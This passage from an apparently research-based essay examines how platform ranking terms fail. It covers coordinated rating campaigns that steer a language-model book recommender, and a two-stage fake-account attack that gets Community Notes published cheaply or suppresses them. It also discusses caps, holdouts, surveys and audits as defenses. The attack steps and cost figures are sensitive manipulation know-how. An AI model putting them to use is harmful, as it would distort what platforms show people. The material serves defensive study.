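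Fedorova and colleagues prove that coordination among users works under certain conditions. Without coordination, readers with minority tastes get popular items they do not like. A large enough group can correct this for one niche item without making anyone's recommendations worse, provided its members don't rate that item as highly as their own favorites. A platform that measures success by engagement benefits too, because the group interacts more.

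They also trained a language model to recommend young-adult books, using data on 85,238 Goodreads users. In the simulation, 80 percent of the readers of popular books each added one book by one of ten neglected authors to their shelves and interacted with that group's earlier work. The model had picked an author's book for 7 to 58 percent of the readers who had shelved it, and afterward it did so for at least 90 percent. Overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2 percent.

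Each author had only 10 to 26 such readers in the test, and a real campaign is unlikely to enlist 80 percent of mainstream readers. The researchers expect smaller groups to succeed but did not test them. A seller with enough fake accounts could also use the same method to push a bad book, and the recommender could not distinguish the two kinds of group from the pattern of ratings alone.

### Manufacturing agreement on Community Notes

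Bridging seems harder to game, since one side's votes are not enough. Community Notes predicts how rater $u$ will rate note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

where $\mu$ is the average rating and $i_u$ is the rater's generosity. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a scale that mostly reflects politics. What remains, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness, and the basic rule publishes a note if this exceeds 0.40.

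The algorithm infers raters' politics from their past ratings, which raters can choose. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe a two-stage attack. First, some of the attacker's accounts rate ordinary notes as if they were on the left, and others as if they were on the right. Then all the accounts rate the target note as helpful, which looks like agreement between opponents.

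The team simulated this on X's real data without touching the live system. Assuming accounts could be anywhere on the political scale, up to 10.7 percent of the notes with below-median scores could be published with fewer than ten ratings each. For the narrower range that the simulated accounts reached, the figure was 7.0 percent. None of the notes that raters had clearly rejected could be published with so few ratings. Ten accounts at $3 a month and ten ratings at 5 cents each would cost $30.50.

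A "not helpful" vote can raise a note's score. The algorithm in effect fits a line through the ratings, ordered by the raters' politics, and uses the line's height at the political center as the score. If all the raters so far are moderately left and approve of the note, a rejection from someone further left tilts the line so that it is higher at the center, which raises the score.

Attackers can also suppress notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the public algorithm on simulated raters. When about 20 percent of the raters voted down helpful notes from one political side, the published share of that side's notes fell from around 20 percent to 1 percent, while the other side's notes were hardly affected. If honest raters were polarized or picked notes by political side, as few as 5 percent could be enough. Many helpful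 notes went unpublished even without attackers.

X had about 1.15 million raters by June 2025, so 5 percent would be nearly 58,000. Selvam and colleagues' attack on a single note is much more practical. But their cost estimate covers only the core algorithm, and X has other protections, such as checks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together. Neither paper measured how often real attacks succeed.

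### Good estimates of the wrong thing

Gaming makes a score worse after people learn about it, but a term can also have the wrong target from the start, even if nobody reacts to it. For example, Facebook could have predicted every comment perfectly and still given points to insults.

A term may leave out a group. LinkedIn's author term could measure encouragement to authors perfectly and still not count the harm to someone a post attacks. A term may also have the wrong sign. A platform might count every toxic post it hides as a benefit to later audiences, but in one experiment hiding such posts increased viewers' anxiety and depression. A term can also easily miss slow effects, such as a Polish party's reported turn to negative posts after Facebook changed its ranking.

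A platform can partly distinguish gaming from misspecification by checking the term again after a year. If the term used to predict the benefit to authors and no longer does, people have probably adapted to it. If it still predicts that benefit just as well but other people are worse off, the target is incomplete. More data can repair an estimate, but fixing an incomplete target requires someone to decide to count the people it leaves out.

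### Caps, shrinking and random checks

A cap limits the damage from extreme errors. If effects on others can add at most 3 units, a post whose effect is greatly overestimated still loses to a harmless one that the viewer values 4 units more. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's proof and Facebook's experience with scores that had no upper limit are both good reasons to use caps. But a cap does nothing about moderate errors, and it gives spammers a reason to spread fake reshares over many posts, keeping each just below the cap.

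Shrinking estimates corrects for ordinary noise if the platform knows how large the errors are. But newcomers have the least data, so shrinking their estimates toward zero would remove most of a bonus meant for them. Shrinking toward the average for similar authors is better, but gamers then have a reason to pass as newcomers or to make their data look reliable. If a comment-trading group's steady activity made the error variance appear to fall from 3 to one third, the ranker would keep three quarters of the estimate instead of one quarter.

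Randomized holdouts address the causal type. The platform leaves the term out of some users' feeds, ideally assigning whole clusters of friends together, and compares the results. In the example of new parents, randomly boosting some posts would show that comments did not lead to more posting. A permanent holdout could also show the benefit fading as people learn to exploit the term. Bots that reply to whatever appears in their feeds could still inflate the measured benefit. A holdout also would not detect changes in what authors write for everyone.

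X has added a related check to Community Notes. It recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X requested from contributors, and blocks the note if the two scores differ too much. If X asked a random 1 percent of contributors, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the cost from about $30 to $3,000. Selvam and colleagues, who helped implement the check, estimate its strength from their cost model, not from attacks it has stopped. Attackers now have a reason to keep many accounts ready to answer X's requests.

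### Surveys and later behavior

A survey can show when engagement is a poor measure of value. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system that asks randomly chosen viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. A small model learns to predict these ratings, and the ranker modestly boosts videos with high predicted ratings and demotes those with low ones.

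| Measure of the prediction | Earlier rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that were correct | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Videos predicted to match that did match | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Matching videos that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

In tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. This is good evidence that surveys can improve a ranker without reducing engagement. Random sampling also makes the survey harder to rig than a like button, because fake accounts can't choose which videos they will be asked about.

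The model still gets more than a third of its positive predictions wrong. It also builds on the main ranker's engagement predictions, so if those are wrong about a video, the survey model may be wrong too. Meta surveys only viewers, and someone who loves jokes about the baker can honestly answer that the video matches their interests "a great deal". To estimate effects on others, Meta would also have to survey authors and people mentioned in posts. People would have reason to manipulate those answers too, since a rival could claim to be harmed by every post that mentions them.

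Later behavior can show whether an effect lasts. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Retentive Relevance*, asked users of a large platform how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. The 63,708 answers were better than engagement or two other survey questions at predicting whether people came back the next day. A ranker that used predicted answers also increased retention in live tests and showed people less low-quality content.

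A term that rewards return visits within a day can miss authors who give up slowly, and it may reward visits from people who return only to continue a quarrel. It also encourages authors to end every video on a cliffhanger. A platform could instead check after three months whether authors still post and are glad they do, but it would still need faster checks because spammers can earn a lot in that time.

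### Outside audits

Outsiders can find faults that a company has overlooked or has no reason to fix. X publishes the code and ratings behind Community Notes, which made both studies of manipulation possible. Truong and colleagues could not study Meta or TikTok in the same way because neither gives access to its data or algorithm. Attackers can use public data too. Selvam and colleagues estimate that preparing the text of every note for a model that predicts scores would cost at most $20. X delays the data by 48 hours, which forces attackers to guess the scores of new notes but doesn't stop them.

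An auditor also has to choose a measure that fake activity cannot easily improve. *CoSimRec* (2026), a simulator of coordinated campaigns, measures the share of ordinary users' recommendations that a campaign's posts take up. It counts clicks by the campaign's own accounts as effort spent on the attack, not as success. A platform that knows the audit's measure can still improve that measure while neglecting everything else, so auditors should vary their samples and questions without notice.

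Audits are probably the best defense against a target that leaves people out, provided the auditor looks beyond the platform's users. An auditor could randomly sample widely seen posts, contact the people named in them and ask what happened afterward. That would reach the baker, who has no account and so doesn't appear in the platform's surveys or experiments.
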